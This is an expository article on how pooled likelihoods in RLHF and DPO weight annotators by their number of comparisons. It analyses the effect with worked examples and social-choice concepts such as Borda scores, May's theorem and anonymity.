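# Unequal numbers of comparisons per annotator and equal weighting in preference learning

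## How comparisons from many people train one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's behavior using people's judgments of its outputs. A model trained only on internet text can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. No one can write out in full which answers would count as good, but people can much more easily pick the better of two answers. RLHF collects many such choices, fits a numerical score to them, and trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

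The people who make the choices are annotators, and each recorded choice is a comparison. Some annotators supply far more comparisons than others. The usual training formula weights every comparison equally, so an annotator who supplies ten times as many comparisons as another gets about ten times the weight, often without anyone deciding on this.

### From a comparison to a deployed model

RLHF has four steps, and the first is to collect the comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. In an early and influential version, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed annotators pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and annotators took three to five seconds on average to choose. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues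 had annotators chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn, which gave about four comparisons per conversation (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one person could produce up to 36 comparisons from one prompt.

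Next the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of text. That number is the score for a given prompt and response. The developer adjusts the model until the responses annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the third step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from where it started. If the developer sets a weak penalty, even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability from one response to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that optimization can in this way magnify errors that looked minor when the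 reward model was fitted.

Finally, the developer deploys the model. The cycle then often starts again, with annotators comparing the new model's outputs. Bai's team retrained on fresh comparisons roughly once a week.

AI developers still use comparisons from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers it engages through outside platforms. OpenAI counts information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data of GPT-5.6, a category wide enough to include comparisons. Other teams skip the first two steps and use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, takes its scores from a public reward model and its prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022, and collects no new human judgments. A reused reward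 model reflects the mix of judgments it was trained on, so a weighting that one group never considered can affect other groups' models.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the pooled likelihood

Fitting a score to choices requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians of those names published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The model then gives the probability that a beats b as

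P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a scores 1.5 and b scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a wins about 73 comparisons in 100. With equal scores the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

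The predictions can be quite accurate. Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of responses by their score gap and checked how often annotators had preferred the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. But this is evidence about the pool's average choice, and a reward model can predict the pool's overall win rates very well and still predict individual annotators' choices poorly.

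To fit the scores, the developer looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Let the pool hold N comparisons, and let comparison k consist of a prompt x_k, the preferred response y_k⁺ and the rejected response y_k⁻. The quantity to maximize is the pooled likelihood (strictly, its logarithm):

Σ_k log σ( r(x_k, y_k⁺) − r(x_k, y_k⁻) ), with k running from 1 to N.

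Each comparison adds one term, which is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred response much higher than the other and strongly negative when it scores the other response much higher. Researchers usually flip the sign and minimize the result, called a "loss", which is equivalent.

Each term in the formula contains a prompt, a winner and a loser. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives exactly these three items as the standard format of a preference dataset. Even if the developer's files record which annotator made each comparison, the formula doesn't use that information. It is harder to say whether this makes the training anonymous in the sense that a fair election is, since leaving out names does not guarantee people an equal say.

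The omission of annotator identity dates from a problem setup with only one annotator. Christiano and colleagues described "a human overseer" and stored each judgment as two clips and a label. With one overseer, there was no need to record who made each judgment, although their experiments used several contractors. To allow for accidental errors, they also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, and they used the same rate for everyone. Later teams kept the formula but collected comparisons from more people.

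Bai and colleagues treat all their comparisons "as binary and of equal weight". They were referring to strength of preference, not to how much each annotator should count. Their interface let annotators mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and ignored the strength of the rest. Weighting every comparison equally still means that each annotator's total weight is proportional to the number of comparisons they contribute.

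A reward model's loss does not have to weight every comparison equally. InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers, which has 36 pairs, carries no more total weight than a ranking of four, which has six. Because this division is done separately for each prompt, an annotator who ranks twice as many prompts still has twice the weight. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also reports a limit of 200 prompts per user ID, which kept heavy users from dominating the prompts, but the loss has no similar limit for the people who judged the answers.

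### Direct preference optimization has the same sum

Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this, and the method became a common alternative. DPO still has the weighting problem, and a little algebra shows why.

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref for the same probability before training, and β for the strength of the penalty on drifting. The reinforcement learning step described above has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the score gives

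r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains goes into the pooled likelihood in place of r:

Σ_k log σ( β log [π(y_k⁺|x_k) / π_ref(y_k⁺|x_k)] − β log [π(y_k⁻|x_k) / π_ref(y_k⁻|x_k)] ).

The sum has one term for each of the same N comparisons and no symbol for the annotator. (Rafailov's team writes an average instead of a sum, but dividing by N does not change which parameters maximize it.) DPO does give some comparisons more influence than others during training. A comparison has more influence when the language model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. This influence depends only on the model's error, so two annotators who make the same choice on the same pair have the same influence.

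*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, accordingly describes DPO as "learning a reward model at its core". For weighting, the relevant point in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is that DPO replaces the explicit reward model but provides no theory of whose preferences count.

### Fitting one score to many people is a way of voting

According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual method assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting choices are noise around a common truth. If annotators did share one standard of quality and differed only by occasional mistakes, more comparisons would give a better estimate of that standard, and it would matter little that some annotators supplied more of them than others.

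Annotators often disagree. Those who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai's team at Anthropic found that its own researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or haste and some surely comes from people wanting different things, but the agreement rate alone cannot separate the two.

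Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical case where this difference matters. A company builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college and trains it on its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms students who could not afford college without the grant. The data doesn't show that there were two groups, because income affected the choices but was never an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan et al. call such missing information "hidden context" and include the annotator's identity in it.

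A small calculation shows what the fit does with a disagreement. Take one pair of responses, a and b, and 100 comparisons of them, of which 70 favor a. With d for the score gap r(a) − r(b), the pooled likelihood is

70 log σ(d) + 30 log (1 − σ(d)).

The slope of the log-likelihood is 70 − 100σ(d), which is zero when σ(d) = 0.70, or d ≈ 0.85. The fitted reward model therefore reproduces the 70-to-30 split in the comparisons. This gives the same winner as counting votes, although nobody chose a voting rule, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward that winner.

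With many possible responses, the tally becomes a Borda score, a measure known in the study of elections since the eighteenth century. A response's Borda score is the average probability that it beats a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores, given unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model free to assign any score to any response. The argument extends the calculation above. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate, and one response has a higher predicted average than another only if it has a higher score. In practice these conditions hold only roughly, so reward models tend to rank responses by Borda score but may not do so exactly.

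Borda scores favor responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a narrower majority loves and the rest dislike. Other rules would rank these responses differently, and a developer can switch rules without noticing. For example, some teams collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

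Results like these come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call the rule inside RLHF "rather intransparent or flawed".

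One limit of the comparison with elections directly affects weighting. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the textbook election as having a fixed list of candidates, all of whom each voter ranks on a single ballot. An RLHF annotator sees only a small sample from an endless supply of responses, with no guarantee about who judges which ones. Annotators submit their judgments one at a time, and one person can submit more than another.

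### Comparisons and people

Suppose there are m annotators, and let the comparison count n_i be the number of comparisons that annotator i supplied. The pool then contains N = n_1 + … + n_m comparisons. The comparison share of annotator i, λ_i = n_i / N, is the fraction of the pool that came from that annotator.

If three annotators supply 600, 300 and 100 comparisons, then N is 1,000 and their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Equal shares would be one third each. Real pools can be much more uneven than this.

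RLHF theory mostly ignores these shares. Halpern and colleagues, for example, define the preference that a reward model should learn as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. If one of the three annotators is drawn at random, each has a one in three chance of being chosen. But the reward model learns from the pooled comparisons, and a comparison drawn at random from that pool has a six in ten chance of being the first annotator's. The pooled likelihood would be the same whether the 70 choices in favor of response a came from 70 people who each answered once or from one person who answered 70 times, because it counts comparisons rather than people.

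## How a pooled fit turns comparison counts into voting weight

The pooled likelihood does not identify annotators, but if we know who made each comparison, we can group its terms by person. This leaves the total unchanged and shows how much weight each person has.

### The same sum, sorted by annotator

Take the comparisons that annotator i made, add up their terms in the pooled likelihood, and divide by n_i. Call the result ℓ_i(r). It is annotator i's average log-likelihood, and it measures how well the reward model r predicts that person's choices, per comparison. The pooled likelihood is then

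Σ_i n_i · ℓ_i(r), with i running from 1 to m.

Dividing by N turns this into Σ_i λ_i · ℓ_i(r), so the developer is maximizing a weighted average of how well the reward model fits each person, with each person weighted by their share of the comparisons. If one annotator supplied 400 comparisons and another supplied 25, the fit will slightly improve predictions for the first even if predictions for the second get worse by up to 16 times as much per comparison.

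Theoretical work often avoids this problem by assuming equal counts. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write the likelihood as a double sum, over users and then over each user's comparisons, and assume "for exposition" that every user supplies the same number of comparisons. The common factor n_i then drops out, so averaging over comparisons gives the same result as averaging over people. With unequal counts, the two averages can differ, sometimes by enough to change which response wins.

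### Ten annotators and one choice

Let A and B be two kinds of response, say a brief answer and a long one, and suppose the annotators face the same choice between them on many prompts. Annotator i prefers A in a fraction p_i of their comparisons. With d for the score gap r(A) − r(B), the pooled log-likelihood is

Σ_i n_i [ p_i log σ(d) + (1 − p_i) log (1 − σ(d)) ].

The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of log (1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). Putting these in, most of the terms cancel and the slope of the whole sum is Σ_i n_i (p_i − σ(d)). At the best fit this slope is zero, so

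σ(d) = Σ_i n_i p_i / N = Σ_i λ_i p_i.

The fitted win rate of A is the average of the annotators' own rates, weighted by comparison share.

Now suppose there are ten annotators. Two of them supply 400 comparisons each and prefer A 90% of the time. The other eight supply 25 each and prefer B 90% of the time. A wins 720 of the 800 comparisons from the first two annotators and 20 of the 200 from the other eight, or 740 of the 1,000 in the pool. The fitted win rate is 0.74, and the score gap is log(0.74/0.26), or about +1.05.

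If each person counts equally, the average rate of choosing A is (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1)/10 = 0.26, which corresponds to a gap of about −1.05. The reward model scores A higher than B, even though eight of the ten people prefer B.

An annotator's influence depends on how decisive they are as well as on their share of the comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives σ(d) − ½ = Σ_i λ_i (p_i − ½), so each annotator shifts the result away from an even split by their share times their decisiveness. Someone who makes 400 of 1,000 comparisons and prefers A 60% of the time shifts the result as much (0.4 × 0.1) as someone who makes 100 and prefers A 90% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). An annotator who chooses at random moves the result toward a tie, and the more comparisons they make, the stronger this effect is.

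### Unequal counts matter when they go with preferences

The size of the error has a simple form. Write n̄ for the average comparison count and p̄ for the average of the p_i, with each annotator counted once. Since N = m · n̄, the pooled rate is the average of the products n_i p_i, divided by n̄. Subtracting p̄ gives

pooled rate − equal-annotator rate = [ average of n_i p_i − n̄ · p̄ ] / n̄ = Cov(n_i, p_i) / n̄.

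Cov is the covariance across annotators. It is positive when people who label more also tend to prefer A, negative when they tend to prefer B, and zero when count and preference have no linear relation. In the example, the average of n_i p_i is 74 and n̄ · p̄ is 100 × 0.26 = 26, so the covariance is 74 − 26 = 48. Dividing by n̄ = 100 gives 0.48, the difference between 0.26 and 0.74.

In another case with the same counts, one of the two busy annotators and four of the other eight prefer A 90% of the time, and the rest prefer B 90% of the time. The pooled and equally weighted rates are then both 0.5, and the covariance between counts and preferences is zero. Unequal counts do harm only when they are correlated with preferences.

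The covariance is also the correlation between n_i and p_i times their standard deviations. So the error can be large only if counts vary a lot relative to their average, people disagree a lot, and counts correlate with preferences. In the ten-annotator pool, the standard deviation of the counts is 1.5 times their average, the standard deviation of the preferences is 0.32, and the correlation is 1, so the product is again 0.48.

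Because p_i differs from question to question, the same comparison counts can badly distort the pooled result on one question and barely affect it on another. If everyone prefers correct arithmetic to wrong arithmetic, it hardly matters who labeled most. But if the busiest annotators happen to like bluntness, their extra comparisons could skew the result on whether a chatbot should give medical advice bluntly.

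Statistical treatments often assume a sampling scheme that rules out the covariance. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the population's preference as the average of p_i over people and assumes that each label comes from an independently drawn annotator. The share of labels favoring a response is then an unbiased estimate of that average. One person may still be drawn more often than another by chance, but not because of what they prefer. In practice, annotators usually join once and then label as much as they like or as much as the developer assigns.

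An unbiased pooled rate is correct on average over many possible pools, but a developer trains on only one. Suppose two of the ten people prefer A 90% of the time, the other eight prefer B 90% of the time, and chance decides which two become the busy annotators. There are 45 possible pairs. In 28, both busy annotators prefer B, and the pooled rate of choosing A is 0.14. In 16, one prefers A and the other prefers B, and the rate is 0.44. In the last, both prefer A, and the rate is 0.74. The average over all 45 is 0.26, the correct value, but none of the three possible rates is close to it. So when a few people supply most of the data, a developer cannot rely on random assignment to make the pooled rate accurate.

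Dropping an annotator gives that person a weight of zero, which can change results substantially in practice. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgment of harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They chose whom to drop by inconsistency, not by comparison count, so this result doesn't show whether annotators who made more comparisons prefer different responses. Testing that would mean computing the covariance between comparison counts and preferences, which requires a record of who made each comparison.

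### Weight on one prompt and weight on the others

When there are many prompts, a person's share of all comparisons no longer describes their weight on any particular one. Suppose for now that the reward model can set the scores on each prompt independently. The calculation for A and B then applies to each prompt separately, using each person's share of the comparisons on that prompt. If only one person labeled a prompt, that person supplies all the direct evidence about it, however few comparisons they made elsewhere.

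In some datasets, no two annotators rate the same item. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that this is true of PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments of chatbot conversations, which assigns one participant to each conversation. Even if all of PRISM's participants made the same number of comparisons, they would not have an equal say on any one conversation.

Jha also measured how much the choice of annotators affects the results of individual comparisons in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These comparisons are probably easier than the rest, so Jha treats the figure as a lower bound. The two groups' average results still ranked the dataset's six language models in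 the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, and Jha conjectures, without testing it, that the disagreements carry over into its training.

Real reward models compute the scores for all prompts from the same internal features, so one person's judgments can affect prompts they never saw. Suppose one annotator compares 90 pairs of answers to medical questions and prefers the more cautious answer 90% of the time. Another compares 10 pairs of answers to legal questions and prefers the more cautious answer 10% of the time. A reward model with a separate score for caution in each subject would predict a preference for the cautious answer with probability 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in law, so each annotator would determine the result for their own subject. A reward model with a single score for caution has to fit one probability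 to both subjects, which is the average over all 100 comparisons, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It would therefore favor cautious answers to legal questions, even though the only annotator who compared legal answers usually preferred the less cautious one. A large reward model can distinguish medicine from law, so it may not predict exactly 0.82 for both, but it will carry over some of the medical annotator's preference to legal questions.

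Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how far a judgment carries when scores are linear. In their model a list of numbers φ(x, y) describes each response, and the score is θ · φ(x, y), where θ is the list of weights to fit. A query z consists of a prompt and two candidate responses, and α_z is the difference between the two responses' descriptions. Giving slightly more weight to annotator i's judgments on query z moves the pooled fit θ̂ in proportion to

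( σ(α_z · θ_i) − σ(α_z · θ̂) ) · H⁻¹ α_z,

where θ_i holds annotator i's own weights. The bracket is the gap between this person's chance of preferring the first response and the chance that the pooled model predicts. The matrix H records how much evidence the pool already contains about each feature, and its inverse makes the shift larger where evidence is thin. So an annotator with few comparisons can have a good deal of influence over an unusual kind of prompt. Extra comparisons from someone whose choices the model already predicts well change little.

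### The pooled model as a lottery among annotators

The same paper extends the formula Σ_i λ_i p_i from one choice to many. It assumes that the value each person places on a response is linear in the shared features, so that person i values response y at θ_i · φ(x, y). A deployed model with weights θ picks the first response to query z with probability σ(α_z · θ). Person i's expected benefit from that model, compared with a coin flip on every query, is then θ_i · ψ(θ), where

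ψ(θ) = the average over deployment queries of α_z ( σ(α_z · θ) − ½ ).

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact. Two models with the same impact give every person the same expected benefit, even if they answer particular queries differently.

Let μ_z be the fraction of labels on query z that favor the first response. At the pooled fit the slope of the likelihood is zero, which in the linear model means that (μ_z − σ(α_z · θ̂)) α_z averages to zero over the training queries. If the deployed model meets the same mix of queries, μ_z can therefore replace the model's own probability in the formula for impact:

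ψ(θ̂) = the average over deployment queries of α_z (μ_z − ½).

This is their Proposition 4. The right-hand side is also the impact of a lottery that needs no reward model. For each query, the lottery draws one annotator, with probability equal to that annotator's share of the labels on the query, and gives the answer that annotator would choose. The pooled model and the lottery have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare. With a single query, the result reduces to σ(d) = Σ_i λ_i p_i.

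The medical and legal annotators show how much the equivalence depends on its assumptions. The lottery gives the cautious answer to 90% of medical questions and 10% of legal ones, while the pooled model, with one score for caution, gives it to 82% of both. If users ask nine medical questions for every legal one, as in training, both methods give cautious answers 82% of the time overall. Anyone who values caution equally in the two subjects does equally well under either method. Someone who wants caution about medicine and bluntness about law would do better under the lottery, but a model with a single feature for caution cannot represent that person's preferences. If half the users' questions are legal instead, the lottery's overall rate falls to 50% while the pooled model's stays at 82%, so the equivalence fails even for people whose preferences the model can represent. Wojtowicz and colleagues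 acknowledge that their features may omit things people care about and that developers may not know what users will ask after deployment.

Their Corollary 1 describes what happens as labeling errors disappear and each annotator always picks the response they value more. The chance of each answer is then the fraction of votes for it, weighted by labeling share on that query. If those shares are also the same on every query, the pooled model has the impact of a random dictatorship, a rule that draws one person by lottery, with fixed chances, and follows that person's preference. In the ten-annotator pool each busy annotator would hold a 40% chance of being drawn and each of the others 2.5%. Wojtowicz and colleagues remark that ordinary RLHF already fixes these chances implicitly, through who enters the labeling pool. (They also study a version with equal chances, which requires fitting each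 annotator separately.)

Real labels contain errors, and the paper bounds the resulting gap. The distance between the pooled model's impact and the random dictatorship's is at most

A · Σ_i λ_i e^(−η m_i),

where A is the average length of α_z, η measures how precisely people choose, and m_i is the smallest difference in value that annotator i sees between the two responses to any deployment query. In the example with A and B, annotators who choose their favorite 90% of the time give a bound of about 0.11. The actual gap is 0.06, since error-free labels would have produced a win rate of 0.80 instead of 0.74. With thousands of varied queries the bound is much less useful. Almost everyone will be close to indifferent on some query, which makes m_i nearly zero and the bound nearly as large as A itself. The random dictatorship is best read as an idealized limit, and the lottery of Proposition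 4, which allows for errors, as the closer description.

The equivalence with the lottery holds for a model that answers with the fitted probabilities, but reinforcement learning can also move the deployed model away from them. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, training with penalty strength β leaves it giving A with probability σ(d/β). At β = 1 this is the fitted 0.74, so users get B about a quarter of the time. At β = 0.1 the probability of A is above 0.9999. Training has turned a lottery weighted by comparisons into a majority vote weighted by comparisons, and the eight people who prefer B almost never get it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that scaling up the fitted weights helps people whose preferences align with them across the deployment queries and harms people whose preferences oppose them.

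### Borda scores over comparisons

With more than two responses to rank, each annotator's share of the comparisons affects the ranking through the Borda score, which is a response's average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The theorem that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score doesn't specify whose chances are averaged. Siththaranjan and colleagues average over a distribution of hidden context. When the hidden context is the annotator's identity and the data is a pool of comparisons, that distribution weights each annotator by their share of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues build this weighting into their definition of a response's Borda score as the fraction of the comparisons involving it that it wins.

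Siththaranjan's team also prove an identity that separates the annotators' contributions. If people choose without error and every annotator's comparisons cover the responses evenly, it becomes

Borda score of a = Σ_i λ_i · F_i(a),

where F_i(a) is the percentile at which annotator i would place response a among all the responses. A percentile cannot exceed 1, so a person who feels very strongly about a response cannot add more than their comparison share to its score. Supplying more comparisons does raise that limit.

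Small differences in groups' shares of the comparisons can change which option wins. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups of people judging summaries. One group strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. With equal weight for each group, medium summaries have the highest Borda score, winning about 50.3% of their comparisons with the other two lengths, against 49.8% for long and for short. If group sizes and preferences stay the same but the group that favors long summaries supplies 36% of the comparisons and the others 32% each, long summaries win about 51.7% and medium ones 49.9%, so the reward model ranks long summaries first.

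The responses that developers choose to show also affect the ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two responses is best. Raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This dependence remains even with unlimited comparisons. An annotator's influence on a response's rank therefore depends on both how many comparisons they make and which alternatives appear in them.

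## Which senses of anonymity and equal voting fail

In an ordinary election, equal treatment means that names don't matter, everyone has one vote, and copying a ballot is fraud. When annotators answer different numbers of questions, the pooled likelihood satisfies some of these guarantees but not others. Weighting annotators equally only partly fixes this.

### Anonymity and majority rule

Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if its outcome depends on which votes people cast and not on who cast them. Suppose m people choose between A and B, and write v_i = 1 if person i votes for A and v_i = −1 if they vote for B. An anonymous rule gives the same decision for the list v_1, …, v_m in any order. Conitzer and colleagues describe anonymity as the outcome staying the same if two voters swap ballots before submitting them, though they leave open whether AI developers should always want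 this property.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, one of which is anonymity. The other three, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states them, are universal domain (the rule handles every possible list of votes), neutrality (reversing every vote reverses the decision) and positive responsiveness (a switch toward A never hurts A, and it breaks a tie in A's favor). Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of slides on the proof, gives the example of majority rule with one person's vote counted twice, which fails only anonymity.

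The pooled likelihood behaves like Hansen's example. Suppose annotator i compares A with B n_i times and always gives the same vote v_i, which is +1 for A or −1 for B. The fitted score gap favors A exactly when Σ_i n_i v_i is positive, so the fit is a weighted majority rule with comparison counts as the weights. This rule gives a result for every list of votes, treats A and B alike and responds to every change of mind. By May's theorem, it can therefore differ from majority rule among people only by violating anonymity. But if each comparison counts as a separate voter, the fit meets all four of May's conditions and is simple majority rule among comparisons.

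May's theorem covers only two options. With three or more, plurality voting and adding up ranks both satisfy his conditions, according to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hansen quotes. The definition of anonymity still applies, but it becomes ambiguous for another reason.

### Swapping records and swapping preferences

May's voters all answer the same question once, so a ballot is simply a preference. An annotator's record also contains the questions that the annotator happened to receive. Write Q_i for those questions and P_i for annotator i's preferences, which govern how they would answer any question. There are then two ways to swap annotators:

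- Record anonymity: the result stays the same when annotators swap names together with their whole sets of questions and answers, so that Q_i and P_i move together.
- Preference anonymity: the result stays the same when annotators swap preferences while each keeps the same assigned questions, so that only P_i moves.

(Where answers involve chance, "the result" here means the result once chance errors have averaged out.)

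The pooled likelihood satisfies record anonymity, because swapping names only changes the order of the terms in a sum. But it fails preference anonymity. Suppose three annotators judge A against B 60, 20 and 20 times. The first always picks A and the other two always pick B, so A wins 60 of the 100 comparisons. If the first two swap preferences but keep their workloads, one person in three still prefers A, but A wins only 20 comparisons and loses. In the ten-annotator pool described earlier, one such swap between a busy and an occasional annotator lowers A's rate from 0.74 to 0.44.

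Record anonymity is a weak protection. A rule that ignored everyone except the person with the longest record would satisfy it, as long as the rule didn't depend on that person's name. If all annotators receive the same questions, swapping preferences is the same as swapping records, which is why election theory needs only one definition of anonymity.

Equal-annotator weighting divides each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator made. The developer then maximizes Σ_i ℓ_i(r), the unweighted sum of the annotators' average log-likelihoods. With the three annotators above, A's rate is one third both before and after the swap.

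That worked because all three judged the same pair. The medical and legal annotators described earlier judged different subjects, so a reward model with a separate score for caution in each subject learns caution in medicine and bluntness in law. If the two annotators swap preferences, it learns bluntness in medicine and caution in law. Equal-annotator weighting gives each of them half the total weight before and after the swap, so no inequality in weight remains to correct.

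It restores preference anonymity only when everyone's questions come from the same distribution. The expected value of ℓ_i(r) then depends only on annotator i's preferences, so a swap just reorders the terms of the sum. Even then, a swap can change how much the fit varies from one pool to the next, because a person with only five comparisons gives a noisier estimate of their preferences.

### Repeating one person's comparisons

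A third property, replication invariance, requires the result to stay the same when one annotator's comparisons are repeated any number of times. This should be easy to satisfy, because the copies add no new information.

The pooled likelihood fails this condition. If a developer's files contain k copies of annotator i's record, that annotator's part of the sum grows from n_i · ℓ_i(r) to k · n_i · ℓ_i(r). In the pool of 60, 20 and 20, suppose the second annotator's 20 comparisons appear three times. Without any new judgments, B's wins rise from 40 to 80 while A's stay at 60, so the winner changes from A to B.

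Equal-annotator weighting passes because copying an annotator's whole record leaves its average unchanged. Copying only part of the record still moves some of that annotator's fixed weight from their other questions to the copied ones.

Replication invariance concerns repeated judgments, whereas independence of clones, which Conitzer and colleagues discuss, concerns repeated options. Under independence of clones, adding a near-copy of one response shouldn't change whether some other response wins. Borda's rule, which a pooled fit roughly follows, violates this badly. Reweighting annotators won't help, because the problem comes from which responses are on the list.

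Both properties allow new comparisons to change the result. If an annotator judges 20 more prompts, those judgments provide more information about that person's preferences, and under equal-annotator weighting the fit can use it without increasing their total weight.

### Unanimity and majorities

If all annotators have exactly the same preferences, comparison counts cannot matter, because it makes no difference who answers a question. For a single pair, it is enough that every annotator prefers A more often than not. A then wins under any counts, because the pooled rate Σ_i λ_i p_i is a weighted average and so lies between the lowest and highest p_i.

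With three responses, the fit can rank a pair in the opposite order to the one every annotator prefers. Suppose two annotators both prefer a to b, but the first likes a third response, c, best of all and the second likes it least. The first compares a with c ten times and picks c nine times. The second compares b with c ten times and picks b nine times. The fit places c above a by log 9, or about 2.2, and b above c by the same amount, so it scores b about 4.4 higher than a. Equal-annotator weighting gives the same answer, since the annotators' counts are already equal and the reversal comes from who judged which pair.

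Having everyone judge every pair would fix this example, but it isn't always enough. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study voters who each rank all the responses. They cite an earlier result that a Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences when the reward model can give any response any score. They prove that the fit can violate unanimous preferences when scores must be linear in a fixed set of features, even if every voter's ranking fits that linear form. A linear model cannot change one response's score without changing others, so fitting the pairs on which people disagree can push a response's score below that of one everyone considers worse. Unequal counts are not the cause, since every voter ranks all the responses.

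Majorities have less protection than unanimous groups. In the earlier pool of 60, 20 and 20, two annotators out of three lost to one. Weighting annotators equally lets the two win, but only because all three were equally decisive. Suppose instead that two annotators prefer A 55% of the time and a third prefers B 95% of the time. The equally weighted rate for A is (0.55 + 0.55 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.38, so B wins even though two of the three annotators prefer A. Someone who thinks strong preferences should count for more may welcome that result, but the rule differs from one person, one vote.

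For longer lists of responses, Ge and colleagues define pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the model can represent a ranking that agrees with the majority of voters on every pair, the rule must return that ranking. A linear Bradley–Terry fit fails this requirement too, even when every pair is compared the same number of times.

### Weight and power

An annotator's weight is their share of the comparisons, and their power is their ability to change which response wins. The two can differ widely even when annotators compare only one pair of responses and never contradict themselves.

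If three annotators make 51, 25 and 24 comparisons, the first always has a majority and decides alone. The other two have no power, although they supply nearly half the data. If the counts are 49, 49 and 2, any two annotators form a majority. Each annotator decides the outcome when the other two disagree, so all three have equal power, including the one who made only two comparisons.

| Comparison counts | Who can decide | Power |
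|---|---|---|
| 51, 25, 24 | The first annotator alone | All with the first |
| 49, 26, 25 | Any two together | Equal |
| 49, 49, 2 | Any two together | Equal |

Between the first two rows the counts barely change, but the first annotator goes from complete control to one vote in three.

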